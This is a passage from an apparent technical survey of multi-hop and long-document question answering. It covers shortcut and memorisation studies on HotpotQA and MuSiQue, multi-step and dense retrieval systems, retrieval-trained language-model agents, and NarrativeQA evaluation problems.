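A system that reaches the answer through the bridge entity should be able to name that entity. To test this, Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) split 1,000 bridge questions into their two steps and checked the results by hand. One question was when Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film in which Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a former New York detective. A system correctly answered 1999 but, when asked to name the film, chose *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*.

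When the three tested systems answered the full question correctly, they still failed at least one sub-question 49.8% to 60.4% of the time. Under a more lenient rule that accepts partly matching answers, the rates work out to about 38% to 49%. The most common pattern was a wrong first step and a right second step, which fits a model that matches "Guns N' Roses" to the nearest date. But in 6% to 10% of all questions, the systems got the full question and the first step right and the second step wrong by exact match. That looks more like sensitivity to wording than a shortcut, so the failure rate probably overstates how often the systems skipped a hop.

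Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, estimated how much of any model's score comes from disconnected reasoning, which means answering without connecting the paragraphs. Their probe runs a model twice on each question, once without the first gold paragraph and once without the second, and keeps the more confident answer. If that answer is right, the model could have reached it without having both paragraphs in its input at once. They also tested models after a little training on the probe, so that unfamiliar inputs wouldn't unfairly lower their scores.

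XLNet, a pre-trained Transformer, scored 71.9 F1 on the ordinary task. It lost only 17.5 of those points under the probe, about as many as the much simpler 2018 baseline lost. Nearly all of XLNet's improvement over the baseline could therefore have come from better disconnected reasoning. The 17.5 points are best read as a lower limit on connected reasoning, since a model that can guess from one paragraph may still use both when it has them. A model is also penalised if it fills in for the missing paragraph with something it already knows.

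Scoring supporting facts doesn't prevent this. Trivedi and colleagues pooled the sentences or paragraphs that XLNet picked in the two separate runs. After training on this task, XLNet reached 91.2 F1 on supporting paragraphs and 75.7 on supporting sentences without ever seeing both gold paragraphs together. A system can therefore get a good joint F1 by finding two relevant paragraphs independently.

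As a remedy, they turned each question into a group of three. One version has both gold paragraphs, and the other two each lack one of them. A system gets credit only if it identifies which versions have enough information and answers the complete one correctly. The F1 that XLNet could reach through disconnected reasoning fell from 59.8 to 40.7.

### MuSiQue: composing questions from single steps

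In *MuSiQue* (2021), Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues built a dataset around these problems. They took questions from five single-step datasets, including SQuAD and Natural Questions, and joined pairs in which the answer to one appears in the other. For example, crowd workers combined "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba) into a question about who succeeded Namibia's first president. Some questions chain up to four steps.

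The last step matters most because a model that can answer it alone may score higher by skipping the earlier steps. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability 0.9, so it completes a two-step question 0.9² = 81% of the time and a four-step question 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time. If it can answer the last step alone 85% of the time, skipping the earlier steps raises its accuracy, and the gain grows with the length of the chain. A good dataset should make a model less likely to answer the last step alone than to complete the whole chain.

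Trivedi and colleagues took four measures to achieve this:

- They hid the first answer in the second question, as in "Who succeeded ___?", and gave it to trained models with the gold paragraph and nine distractors. If the models could still answer, they discarded the pair. Only 26.5% of second questions survived.
- They discarded first questions that models could answer without a paragraph. This removes questions whose answers the models remembered.
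- They kept every single-step question, answer and paragraph in the training set out of the test set.
- They gave each question 20 paragraphs and took the distractors from paragraphs that are gold for other questions, so a paragraph's style doesn't reveal its role.

The resulting dataset has 24,814 questions. The table compares answer F1 on this dataset and on HotpotQA. All models were trained on about 20,000 questions per dataset, and the same workers answered 125 questions from each.

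| Reader | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 78.0 |
| Model with one paragraph | 64.8 | 32.0 |
| Model trained for disconnected reasoning | 68.8 | 37.8 |
| Model with the question but no paragraphs | 19.6 | 4.6 |
| Model with the paragraphs but no question | 18.4 | 3.4 |

The best ordinary model scored 49.8 on MuSiQue, 28 points below people. That is about three times the gap on HotpotQA, although people found MuSiQue only slightly harder. The best model overall, which splits each question into steps and answers them in turn, scored 57.9 on two-step questions and 28.1 on four-step ones.

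Part of the gap is deliberate, because the team removed questions that 2021 models could answer through shortcuts. The gap therefore measures the weaknesses of those models in particular, though this doesn't make the remaining questions unfair. Without the filters on first and second questions, the one-paragraph model scored 59.2 instead of 32.0. With a random split between training and test questions, it scored 85.1, so memorising the training set would have helped on most of the benchmark.

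A stricter version, MuSiQue-Full, pairs each question with a copy that lacks the evidence for one step, like the groups of three described above. The model has to identify which copy is answerable. The one-paragraph model scored 2.3 on this version, and the best model scored 34.8.

Selecting evidence is also easier on HotpotQA than on MuSiQue. In *Modeling Contextual Passage Utility for Multihop Question Answering*, Jain and Garimella (2025) trained a RoBERTa model to rate how useful a passage is for a question. They argue that a passage's usefulness often depends on what the reader has already learned from another, but their model sees only one passage at a time. On HotpotQA, 88% of its top two choices were gold passages, compared with 62% on MuSiQue.

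### How much language models already know

All these studies concern models that got most of their answers from the supplied text. Current language models may also answer from memory, as on TriviaQA, so a correct answer to a question that needs two paragraphs doesn't prove that the model used either one.

In *LastingBench*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models the questions without the accompanying text. GPT-4o had an exact match of 0.41 on HotpotQA and 0.27 on MuSiQue. With the ten paragraphs, it scored 0.69 on HotpotQA, only 0.28 higher. Smaller models had also memorised some of the answers. Without the text, Qwen3-8B scored 0.28 on HotpotQA and 0.07 on MuSiQue.

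Other estimates of closed-book accuracy vary a lot with the model, the prompt and the scoring. *Hi-Q* (2026), which presents a retrieval system, reports 29.4 exact match and 39.7 F1 for GPT-4o-mini on 1,000 HotpotQA questions. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) reports a correctness of 0.67 for a model given no text on a version of HotpotQA, compared with 0.86 for the full system with retrieval. When the prompt did not push the model to guess, its closed-book score was 0.00. A test that lets a model decline to answer can therefore understate how much the model could answer from memory.

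MuSiQue's filters are also out of date, because they removed only questions that 2021 models could answer without documents. Llama-3.3-70B scores over 26 F1 on MuSiQue without documents. Still, *GRASP* (2026), a paper on multi-step evidence search, describes HotpotQA as nearly solved and reports that a Gemini model given no text did surprisingly well on HotpotQA but much worse on MuSiQue.

A correct closed-book answer doesn't show that the model combined two remembered facts. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested how well three recent models combine facts from Wikidata with step-by-step reasoning turned off. When the prompt contained the facts, under invented names and among 16 misleading chains, the models combined up to three of them at least 94% of the time. When they had to recall the facts, they answered only 37% to 64% of two-step questions correctly, although they knew each fact separately.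 On a benchmark built from Wikipedia, many correct closed-book answers may therefore come from a single memorized association, such as the one between Andrew Wood and Malfunkshun, rather than from combining two facts.

### Changing the facts to separate memory from reading

Removing the text shows what a model can answer from memory, but not whether it uses memory when the text is there. Fang and colleagues tried to find out by rewriting HotpotQA questions so that they contradicted the originals, while leaving the paragraphs unchanged. Claude 3 Haiku still gave the original answer 40% of the time. They interpret this as reliance on memory, but the paragraphs still contained the original answer, so a model that overlooked the change in the question would make the same mistake.

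In their other test, they rewrote the evidence to contradict what models know, choosing the version that conflicted most. DeepSeek-V3's score on HotpotQA fell by 30%. Replacing the evidence with a random alternative lowered scores less, which suggests that part of the drop came from the conflict itself. Accepting a false claim about a real place is a different task from reading about an unfamiliar one. *Masking in Multi-hop QA* (2025) also found that models fall back on what they remember even when instructed to use only the supplied text.

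*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) avoids the conflict by replacing the people, places, numbers and dates in 100 Wikipedia excerpts with fictitious ones, while keeping the logic of each text intact. All nine models tested did worse on the fictitious versions when the answer depended on the replaced details, with drops of up to 15.7 points on one type of question. But when the models failed, they rarely gave the real-world answer, so familiar content seems to make reasoning easier without simply supplying the answer. Each question uses a single excerpt, so the study is weaker evidence about combining documents.

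Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) tested that in *SynthWorlds*. They generated two collections of documents from the same Wikidata facts, one with real names and one with invented names (Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, and Toronto becomes Metrovale). They wrote 1,200 matching pairs of multi-hop questions in the style of MuSiQue. Without documents, six models averaged around 20 F1 on the questions with real names and almost 0 on those with invented names, so renaming left the models almost unable to answer from memory.

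When the models received ten documents, including all the gold ones, the advantage of real names disappeared, and some models did better with invented names. This result is more encouraging than MemoReason's, perhaps because Gu and colleagues used larger models on average and their questions require following links between facts but no arithmetic. It suggests that current models can combine facts from a short input without knowing them beforehand, which we could not conclude from the HotpotQA score alone.

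The advantage returned when the models had to search for the documents. With one search per question, the gap between GPT-5-mini's scores with real and invented names was 4 points wider than without any documents, because the search found the needed documents less often in the invented world. Alternating between searching and reasoning narrowed the gap by 5 points for GPT-5-mini and 10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but did not close it. Knowing the subject mainly helped these models find the evidence, a step that HotpotQA's ten-paragraph version leaves out.

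## HotpotQA over all of Wikipedia: searching more than once

The 2018 baseline's answer F1 fell from 58.99 to 34.40 when it had to search all of Wikipedia for the two gold paragraphs. Nearly all of the loss came from bridge questions. On the development set, F1 fell from 59.09 to 30.42 on bridge questions, but only from 55.05 to 50.70 on comparison questions.

### What one search misses

A comparison question usually names both things it compares. For example, the question "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?" contains the titles of both Wikipedia pages, so a single search can find both pages.

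A bridge question leaves out one of the names needed to answer it. Yang and colleagues give the example "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" The word "Radiohead" leads to the band's page, which names Thom Yorke. His date of birth is on his own page, but the question doesn't contain his name, and the words "singer", "songwriter" and "born" fit thousands of other musicians. Yorke's page probably mentions Radiohead too, which gives a search engine something to match, but many second pages have no such link to the question. For example, "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" is about a roller coaster built by the company Mack Rides, and a search for the roller coaster is unlikely to return the company's page.

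The baseline's search placed a given gold paragraph among its ten results about 56% of the time. The reader model needs two gold paragraphs, and the search returned both for only 28% of the development questions. Reading somewhat further down the list would not have solved this, because the average rank of a gold paragraph was about 314.

### Writing a second query

Qi, Lin and colleagues addressed this in *Answering Complex Open-domain Questions Through Iterative Query Generation* (2019). Their system, GoldEn Retriever, searches twice and uses the first results to write the second query. One question asks which of the *Armada* author's novels Steven Spielberg will turn into a film. GoldEn Retriever handles it as follows:

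1. A small neural network selects words from the question as the first query, here the name of the novel *Armada*.
2. An ordinary search engine based on BM25 returns five paragraphs, including the one about *Armada*, which names its author, Ernest Cline.
3. A second network reads the question and those paragraphs and selects "Ernest Cline" as the next query.
4. The search engine returns five more paragraphs, and the reader answers from all ten.

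HotpotQA contains no search queries to learn from, so Qi and colleagues constructed them. They made several candidate queries from the words shared by the text found so far and the gold paragraph still to be found. They then tried each candidate in the search engine and kept the one that retrieved the gold paragraph best. This takes much less computation than letting a model try queries at random, but it requires a dataset that marks its gold paragraphs.

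### The same reader behind different searches

Qi and colleagues also kept the corpus, the reader and the number of paragraphs fixed and changed only the search, so differences in their development set results come from the search.

| Search | Both gold paragraphs among the ten | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The 2018 baseline's search, one query | 28.2% | 36.3 |
| Better search engine, one query | 36.9% | 38.2 |
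| Better search engine, two queries | 61.0% | 49.8 |

A second query added almost twelve points, while a better search engine added two. Let r be the share of questions with both gold paragraphs present, a the reader's average score on those questions, and g its average score on the rest, so that the overall score is ra + (1 − r)g. The last two rows give a − g = 11.6 / 24.1 ≈ 0.48, which puts g at about 0.20 and a at about 0.69. The fit is rough, since the formula predicts 34 for the first row, about two points too low. By this estimate, even a perfect search would have left this reader, which uses no pre-trained language model, near 69. The value of g is fairly high because the reader answered some questions from only one of the two paragraphs.

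The second query was the weaker of the two. Replacing the first query with the one constructed from the gold paragraphs raised F1 from 49.8 to 52.5, and replacing both raised it to 62.3. The network that writes the second query has to choose among the many names in five paragraphs, and it sometimes picks the wrong one. For a question about how many citizens live in the city that contains Yau Ma Tei North, the network searched for the surrounding district instead of Hong Kong.

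### Following Wikipedia's links

Asai, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Retrieve Reasoning Paths over Wikipedia Graph for Question Answering*, replaced the second query with Wikipedia's links. Their graph has 5.2 million opening paragraphs and 23.4 million links between them. The search starts with paragraphs that tf-idf finds for the question, then follows the links.

At each step, a BERT model reads the question together with one candidate paragraph and produces a vector w. A recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of earlier choices in a second vector h, gives the probability of choosing that paragraph:

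P = σ(w · h + b)

Here b is a learned constant and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. After each choice the network updates h, and the linked paragraphs become the next candidates. The search ends when the network chooses a special end symbol, so a path can have any length.

The score of a path is the product of its probabilities. Suppose the network gives the Radiohead page 0.6 and another band's page 0.7. From the Radiohead page, the link to Thom Yorke gets 0.9, for a path score of 0.54, while the best link from the other page gets 0.3, for a path score of 0.21. A system that kept only the best first page would never reach Yorke. Beam search avoids this by keeping several partial paths, eight in this system. Keeping only one lowered F1 on the development set from 72.4 to 68.7.

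With 20 starting paragraphs, the system found both gold paragraphs for 72.7% of questions, compared with 10.0% for the top two tf-idf results. Its answer F1 on the test set was 73.0, which led the official leaderboard in November 2019. On the development set it scored 73.3, about 8 points below the 81.2 it reached with the ten supplied paragraphs. The gap between the same two settings was 24 points for the 2018 baseline.

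Shortcuts are also less useful when searching all of Wikipedia. In the ten-paragraph version, a model that read one paragraph at a time came close to the best systems of 2019. Over all of Wikipedia, when Asai and colleagues restricted paths to a single paragraph, F1 fell from 72.4 to 45.8. A question about the former name of an animal is easy if only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, but that clue doesn't help when the system has to find the paragraph among five million.

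The method has a built-in advantage on HotpotQA. The paragraph pairs for bridge questions come from linked articles, so one gold paragraph nearly always links to the other. Paragraphs in the graph have an average of about 4.5 links, so a system that has found the right first page has a handful of candidates left instead of five million. Asai and colleagues tested how much this matters by replacing Wikipedia's links with those from a program that detects mentions of entities and connects them to their pages, and F1 fell by only 2.3 points. That is reassuring for Wikipedia, where most things have a page of their own, but it is little evidence of how the method would perform on a collection of emails or court filings.

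### Searching again with a new vector

*Answering Complex Open-Domain Questions with Multi-Hop Dense Retrieval* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced MDR, a retriever that extends DPR's dense retrieval to two steps without using links. MDR turns the question into a vector and finds the nearest passages. It then joins the question to each of these passages, turns the combined text into a new vector, and searches the whole collection again. For the Radiohead question, the second vector can reflect the name Thom Yorke because the combined text includes the band's page. Beam search keeps the pairs of passages with the highest sum of the two similarity scores.

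The table gives the share of development questions for which both gold passages are among the first k results.

| Retriever | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| tf-idf, one search | 10.3 | 29.1 | 36.8 |
| tf-idf, plus pages linked from the results | 17.3 | 50.0 | 62.7 |
| Dense retrieval, one search | 25.2 | 45.4 | 52.1 |
| MDR, two searches | 65.9 | 77.5 | 80.2 |

The two-step search found both passages in its first pair more often than a single dense search found them in its top 20 results. A better encoder alone would not have closed that gap. The order of the passages in training was also essential. When Xiong and colleagues trained the retriever without regard to which passage comes first, the share of questions with both passages in the first pair fell from 65.9% to 17.6%, lower than for a single search.

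A second model then rescored the top 100 pairs, which raised the share of questions with both gold passages in the top-ranked pair to 81.2%. The full system scored 75.3 F1 on the test set, 2.3 points more than Asai and colleagues' system. Its lead was larger on joint F1, which also counts the supporting sentences, with 66.6 against 61.2.

Even these recall figures are too low, because HotpotQA marks only one pair of paragraphs as correct for each question. Xiong and colleagues inspected 50 bridge questions that the system got wrong after rescoring, and in half of them it had found a different pair that also answers the question. For a question about which languages Sacagawea's son spoke, the gold pair includes an article about Charbonneau, a place in Oregon, while the system found articles on the son, Jean Baptiste Charbonneau, and on a novel about him.

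Splitting a question into its two steps beforehand brought no large gain when Xiong and colleagues tested it. They took 100 bridge questions that people had already split and filled in the correct answer to the first step. A single-step dense retriever then found both passages in its top two for 50% of the questions, against 54.9% for MDR, though with so few questions the difference could be chance. Splitting can also remove useful clues. For a question about the birthday of the author of *She Walks These Hills*, the second step became a search for Sharyn McCrumb's birthday, and the retriever returned a passage about an actress called Tané McClure. MDR would have included the book's page, which describes McCrumb as a writer, in its query.

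### Ten candidates and five million

*End-to-End Beam Retrieval for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a more accurate way to choose passages. Its model reads the question, the passages already chosen and one new candidate together, so it can compare every word with every other. Given HotpotQA's ten paragraphs, it picked exactly the two gold ones for 97.5% of development questions. On MuSiQue, which has 20 paragraphs and up to four steps per question, it picked the exact set for 79.3%, compared with 53.5% for the best earlier method. With a reader added, it ranked first on HotpotQA's ten-paragraph leaderboard with an F1 of 85.0.

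The method needs a full pass through the model for every candidate, which is practical for 10 or 20 candidates but would take more than five million passes over all of Wikipedia for the first step alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore used it only to reorder 100 pairs found by MDR. It put the right pair first for 82.2% of questions, one point more than MDR's own rescoring. The 100 pairs included the right one for only 85.6% of questions, so the fast first search is the limit at this scale, and better reordering could not have gained much more.

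Retrieval also becomes less accurate as the collection grows. In *S2LMR*, Hu and Ji (2026) tested a retriever trained with Zhang and colleagues' method on synthetic questions whose facts are scattered through very long texts. It missed the first passage it needed 0.4% of the time with 100 candidates and 10% of the time with 400,000. Hu and Ji attribute this partly to training, in which the later steps learn from passages the model chose itself, including wrong ones. The miss rate stayed below 3% for a version trained on the correct earlier passages.

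### The parts of a leading system

Tay and colleagues called the successful systems "highly engineered", and the system of Asai and colleagues shows what this involves. To answer one question, it uses:

- a tf-idf index, which picks 500 starting paragraphs
- a prepared graph of 23.4 million links
- a BERT model that reads each candidate with the question
- a recurrent network that chooses among the candidates
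- a beam search over eight paths
- a larger BERT model that ranks the finished paths and marks the answer

The first step takes 500 passes through BERT, one per starting paragraph. In the second step, each of the eight paths has on average about 4.5 linked paragraphs plus one runner-up from the previous step, which adds roughly 44 passes. Reading the eight finished paths takes another eight passes through the larger model, for a total of about 550 passes per question.

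Training also requires wrong examples. Asai and colleagues gave the retriever about 50 wrong paragraphs per question, including some chosen because a gold paragraph links to them. They also trained the reader on paths with a gold paragraph swapped for a similar but useless one. Without these altered paths, F1 fell from 72.4 to 53.7 because the reader became overconfident about paths that do not hold the answer. The system is complicated, but the retriever fits on a single graphics card, so training doesn't need an especially large amount of computing power.

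MDR has fewer parts, with one encoder, one index of vectors, and a reader that also does the rescoring. Its best result comes from reading 250 passage pairs per question, but when it reads fewer pairs, it matches the older system's accuracy and runs about ten times faster.

Both parts of the objection therefore hold for this version of HotpotQA: a separate retriever is unavoidable with five million paragraphs, and pre-training matters a great deal. Replacing the larger BERT with the smaller one as the reader lowered the F1 of Asai and colleagues' system from 73.3 to 65.8. These results don't test the use of a long context. Although 250 pairs can amount to over 100,000 tokens, MDR's reader takes at most 512 tokens at a time, so it never compares one pair with another.

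### Language models that search while they reason

All these systems learned from HotpotQA's roughly 90,000 training questions. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022), in *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions*, needed only a few worked examples in the prompt. Their method, IRCoT, builds on chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. For the question about Lost Gravity it would work roughly like this:

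1. BM25 retrieves a few paragraphs using the question.
2. The model reads them and writes one sentence of reasoning, for example that Mack Rides manufactured Lost Gravity.
3. That sentence becomes the next query, and BM25 adds the paragraphs it finds.
4. The model writes its next sentence, and the cycle repeats until a sentence states the answer or the model has written eight.
5. A separate call to the model answers the question from the collected paragraphs, at most 15 of them.

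With a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, IRCoT raised recall of HotpotQA's gold paragraphs by 11.3 points over a single search with the question, and raised answer F1 by 7.1 points to 60.7. A 3-billion-parameter model using IRCoT beat the GPT-3 model using a single search, so on these questions better searching made up for the difference in size.

In a hand check of 40 HotpotQA questions, IRCoT also halved the number of answers with a factual error in the reasoning, compared with one search. Without any search, GPT-3 often makes a mistake in its first sentence. Asked for a 1935 MGM musical starring the tap-dancing soloist from *My Feet Keep Dancing*, it took the soloist to be Eleanor Powell and named one of her films, but the soloist was Fayard Nicholas. A single search makes such early errors less likely but still leaves errors later in the reasoning. IRCoT often prevents those too, because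 it searches after each step.

IRCoT's F1 of 60.7 is well below MDR's 75.3, but the scores are not directly comparable because Trivedi and colleagues tested IRCoT on 500 development questions, with no training beyond the examples. IRCoT also makes up to nine calls to a large language model per question.

IRCoT searches after every sentence it generates, even when no search is needed. Tang and colleagues classify such systems as pipelines, not agents, because the designer fixes all the steps in advance, including any loops.

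### Training a model to search

Prompting can produce an agent that makes its own choices about searching, but since 2025 researchers have also trained models to search with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. *Search-R1* (2025) lets the model write a query between two special markers at any point in its reasoning. The search results then go into the text, and the model continues from there. *ReSearch* (2025) uses a similar set-up and trains the model with only a reward for the outcome, without worked examples of reasoning to imitate.

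*Micro-Macro Retrieval* (2026), by Feng, Li and colleagues, follows the training recipe of ReSearch and describes the reward in detail. An attempt that gives a wrong answer in the required format earns 0.1, and one that also gets the format wrong earns 0. An answer that shares words with the reference earns its F1 score, plus two smaller terms described below. The training method, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others on the same question:

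A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose four attempts get rewards of 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, ignoring the smaller terms. The mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.41. The successful attempt gets A ≈ +1.7, and the others get −0.5, −0.5 and −0.7. Training makes everything the model wrote in the successful attempt more likely, including its search queries. It skips the text the search engine returned, since the model did not write it, and the search engine does not change.

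Each search adds text to the model's input, so an agent that searches many times ends up with a long-context problem. Feng and colleagues found that models answer more accurately when the key fact is close to where they write the answer. Their system saves important facts in a short list while it reasons, then copies them back in just before answering. The two extra reward terms check whether the saved facts match the reference answer and whether the final answer matches the saved facts. Neither checks that a fact came from a retrieved passage, so a model can earn the same reward for remembering the answer as for finding it.

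Feng and colleagues trained their 3- and 7-billion-parameter models only on MuSiQue and tested them on HotpotQA and other datasets. This rules out the overlap between training and test questions that inflated earlier scores on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, but what the models learned in pre-training may still have helped them.

*Search-R1* reports average relative improvements of 41% and 20% over retrieval baselines for its two language models, with the same retriever and training data. A 41% improvement on a score of 30, for example, gives about 42. Because the baselines already use a fixed retrieval step, these gains measure the added benefit of learning to search rather than the full benefit of searching over not searching.

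### How much the searching adds

*To Retrieve or To Think?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides that comparison for Llama-3.1-8B and adds results for a new system, EvoCtx. EvoCtx searches once, then runs eight rounds. In each round, a 4-billion-parameter model generates a guess at what information is still missing, and a small text encoder measures the distance between this guess and the material collected so far. If the distance is large, the system searches again. Otherwise, Llama writes a more specific sub-question to guide a later search. The table gives scores on HotpotQA, where accuracy is the share of replies that contain an accepted answer anywhere.

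| Method | Answer F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B without search | 4.4 | 49.2 |
| One search | 51.9 | 56.8 |
| IRCoT | 51.6 | 43.8 |
| EvoCtx | 63.0 | 65.4 |

A single search adds 47 points of F1 but fewer than eight points of accuracy. The model without search evidently gives long replies, which often contain the right answer but score low on F1 because most of their words don't match the reference. Accuracy favors long replies, because they have more chances to include the right phrase and may include it by accident on a yes/no question. The benefit of one search lies between the two figures, probably nearer the lower one. Because g is so high on HotpotQA, an F1 table can suggest that a retrieval system supplied knowledge when it mostly made the model's answers shorter.

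Searching repeatedly did not help by itself. IRCoT scored no better than a single search on F1 and 13 points lower on accuracy, even though it had clearly helped GPT-3. The baselines keep their own prompts, which may put some at a disadvantage. A smaller model may also write worse reasoning sentences, and so worse queries. EvoCtx gained 8.6 points of accuracy over a single search, using nine to 17 calls to language models per question. That is far fewer than the 2019 system's 550 passes, but each call runs a much larger model and generates text.

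These newer results can't be ranked against the older ones because the systems were tested on different questions. Asai, Xiong and their colleagues submitted their systems to the official leaderboard, which keeps the test answers secret. Trivedi and colleagues used 500 development questions, and Feng and colleagues used the full development set of 7,405. The development answers have been public since 2018, so a current model may have seen them in pre-training, and a search agent could then get credit for finding answers the model already knew.

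## NarrativeQA: questions about whole books and film scripts

A HotpotQA question comes with ten paragraphs, which fill two or three pages. NarrativeQA supplies a whole novel or film script, and the evidence may be anywhere in it. A retriever has to search only that one text instead of all of Wikipedia, but finding the right passage for the reader model turned out to be very hard.

### Questions written from a plot summary

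Kočiský and colleagues took books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and film scripts from the web, and matched each with its plot summary on Wikipedia. This gave them 1,567 stories, about half of them books. The stories average about 60,000 tokens and the longest has 430,061.

Crowd workers saw only the summary, and each wrote ten questions with answers, as if to test students who had read the story but not the summary. The web form stopped them from copying text. Other workers then wrote a second answer to each question. The dataset has 46,765 questions, about 30 per story. Only 30% of the answers appear word for word in the story, compared with 44% in the summary.

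NarrativeQA uses the same questions for two tasks, answering from the summary and answering from the story. One question about *Ghostbusters II* is "How is Oscar related to Dana?", and the answer is "her son". In the summary, a single sentence contains "Dana", "Oscar" and "son", so matching words is enough. In the script, Dana sets the brakes on a buggy while a man called Frank makes faces at the baby, Oscar, and then tells her "That's a good-looking kid you got there". The passage doesn't contain the word "son", so a reader has to work out the relationship from the scene. Searching for the names doesn't help much, because characters' names tend to recur throughout a story.

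Some questions also depend on distant parts of the text. One asks which injury kills the hero of *Jacob's Ladder*. An attacker bayonets him in an early scene, but the reader learns only at the end that he died of the wound.

### Why Rouge-L undercounts right answers

Most papers on NarrativeQA report Rouge-L, which looks for the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has length LCS, then

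precision = LCS / words in the answer

recall = LCS / words in the reference

and the score combines the two in the same way as F1. Mou, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Frustratingly Hard Evidence Retrieval for QA Over Books*, give an example in which the question is what relation Morgan is to Wyatt. The references are "Morgan is Wyatt's brother" and "Brothers", and their system wrote "Brother". Against the first reference, precision is 1 and recall is 1/4, so the score is about 0.4. Against the second it is 0, because "brother" and "brothers" are different strings. A correct answer therefore gets less than half the credit.

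The human score on this measure is 57.02 out of 100. Kočiský and colleagues calculated it by scoring one reference answer against the other, so it measures how similarly two people word their answers after reading the same summary, rather than the full story. A system that scores above 57 has not necessarily understood more than a person.

*LiteraryQA* (Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli, 2025) tested whether such measures at least rank systems correctly. All the word-overlap measures in the study agreed poorly with human judges' rankings, while language models used as judges, even small ones, agreed well. A 2019 study had found better agreement for word-overlap measures, but its systems copied words from the summary, so their answers looked like the reference answers.

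The questions also have errors. Bonomo and colleagues found that 8 of the 177 books in the test set were paired with the summary of a different work, which affects 320 questions, or 3% of the test set. They had a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, correct faulty questions and answers, and it changed 38% of those they had kept, although many of the changes were minor rewordings. Their cleaned test set has 138 books and 3,785 questions.

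### The first results on full stories

Kočiský and colleagues called the full-story task intractable because a recurrent network would have to process hundreds of thousands of tokens in sequence. They therefore cut each story into 200-word chunks, chose the chunks most similar to the question by tf-idf, and joined them in story order. The table compares Rouge-L on the test set for the two tasks.

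| Method | From the summary | From the story |
|---|---|---|
| Model that sees only the question | 13.15 | 13.15 |
| Attention Sum Reader, which picks words from the text | 22.26 | 14.02 (20 chunks) |
| Span predictor, a simplified BiDAF | 36.30 | 6.22 |
| Best-matching phrase in the text, found using the answer | 59.92 | 49.94 |
| People who had read the summary | 57.02 | – |

The Attention Sum Reader, given 20 chunks, or about 7% of an average story, scored less than one point higher than a model that read nothing. It did worse than that model on a version of the task that only requires ranking the correct answer among the answers to the story's other questions. The span predictor was the best neural model on summaries but the worst on stories. Kočiský and colleagues suspect that it did poorly on stories because the questions share so few words with them.

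The fourth row shows that the story usually contains phrases close to the reference answer. The models mostly failed to find them, although some of the matches must be coincidental in texts this long.

### Searching inside a book

In *Extractive NarrativeQA with Heuristic Pre-Training* (2019), Frermann published the first new results on the full stories since the original paper. Frermann created training data by automatically marking the phrase in each summary that best matched the reference answer, then fine-tuned BERT on it. The system scored 58.50 on summaries, slightly above the human figure. The same approach scored 15.15 on stories, even though a second BERT model had first selected the 100 most relevant sentences and their neighbours.

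Mou and colleagues focused on retrieval. NarrativeQA doesn't mark which passages support each answer, so they created their own labels to train a retriever. They ran BM25 once with the question and once with the question and answer together, and treated passages that appeared in both lists as positive examples if they also shared enough words with the answer. A BERT model trained on these labels then reordered BM25's top 32 passages. The share of development questions with the exact answer in the top five passages rose from 19.0% to 24.3%. The exact answer appeared anywhere in the 32 passages for only 30.8% of questions, partly because many answers never appear word for word in the text.

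With BART as the reader, the trained retriever raised Rouge-L only from 24.15 to 24.28, while an oracle that searched with the correct answer reached 39.41. Most of the progress since 2017 came from the pre-trained reader.

*Narrative Question Answering with Cutting-Edge Open-Domain QA Techniques*, by the same group, raised the score to 29.21. They pre-trained the retriever with ORQA's inverse cloze task and used Fusion-in-Decoder to read ten passages. They also trained the reader to fill in blanks in the training books, to adapt it to narrative prose. BART scored 16.83 without any text, and the best system scored 39.32 with the oracle's passages. The system's own passages therefore added 12.4 points, about 55% of the 22.5 that the oracle's passages would have added. BART could get more than half of the system's score without any text because a fluent guess of the right type shares some words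 with the reference answer.

Five annotators labelled 1,000 of the questions by type to see what makes them hard. About 75% concern events, and 41% ask how one event relates to another, for example why something happened. The best BART-based system scored 40.5 on questions about relations between characters or things, but 22.9 on questions about causes. The retriever also had more trouble with questions about causes, which often describe an event in words that do not appear in the scene that explains it.

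Longer inputs helped little. ETC, one of the leading long-input models on WikiHop, scored 18.8 on the full stories, and RoBERTa scored 18.0. A retriever and reader built by Izacard and Grave scored 32.0, the best result at the time. So in 2020 and 2021, the objection by Tay and colleagues applied even to NarrativeQA, a benchmark designed for long texts, since its best systems combined pre-training with a separate search.

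### Summarising before the question arrives

Another approach is to shorten the book first. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes GPT-3 models trained to summarise a book one section at a time. Each model shortens every section by a factor of five to ten, then joins the summaries and repeats the process until one remains. People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries, and the training rewarded the kind they preferred.

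For NarrativeQA, a separate question answering model, UnifiedQA, read these summaries instead of the story. It scored 21.0 with the summaries one level below the top and 18.5 with the single final summary, which leaves out more detail. Both scores are well below the 32.0 of Izacard and Grave's system, even though the questions were written from summaries, which should favour this approach.

Summarising in stages loses information that matters only in context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. Given only that passage, the model wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. Hints spread across a novel, such as signs of growing resentment, may each be too minor to appear in a section's summary.

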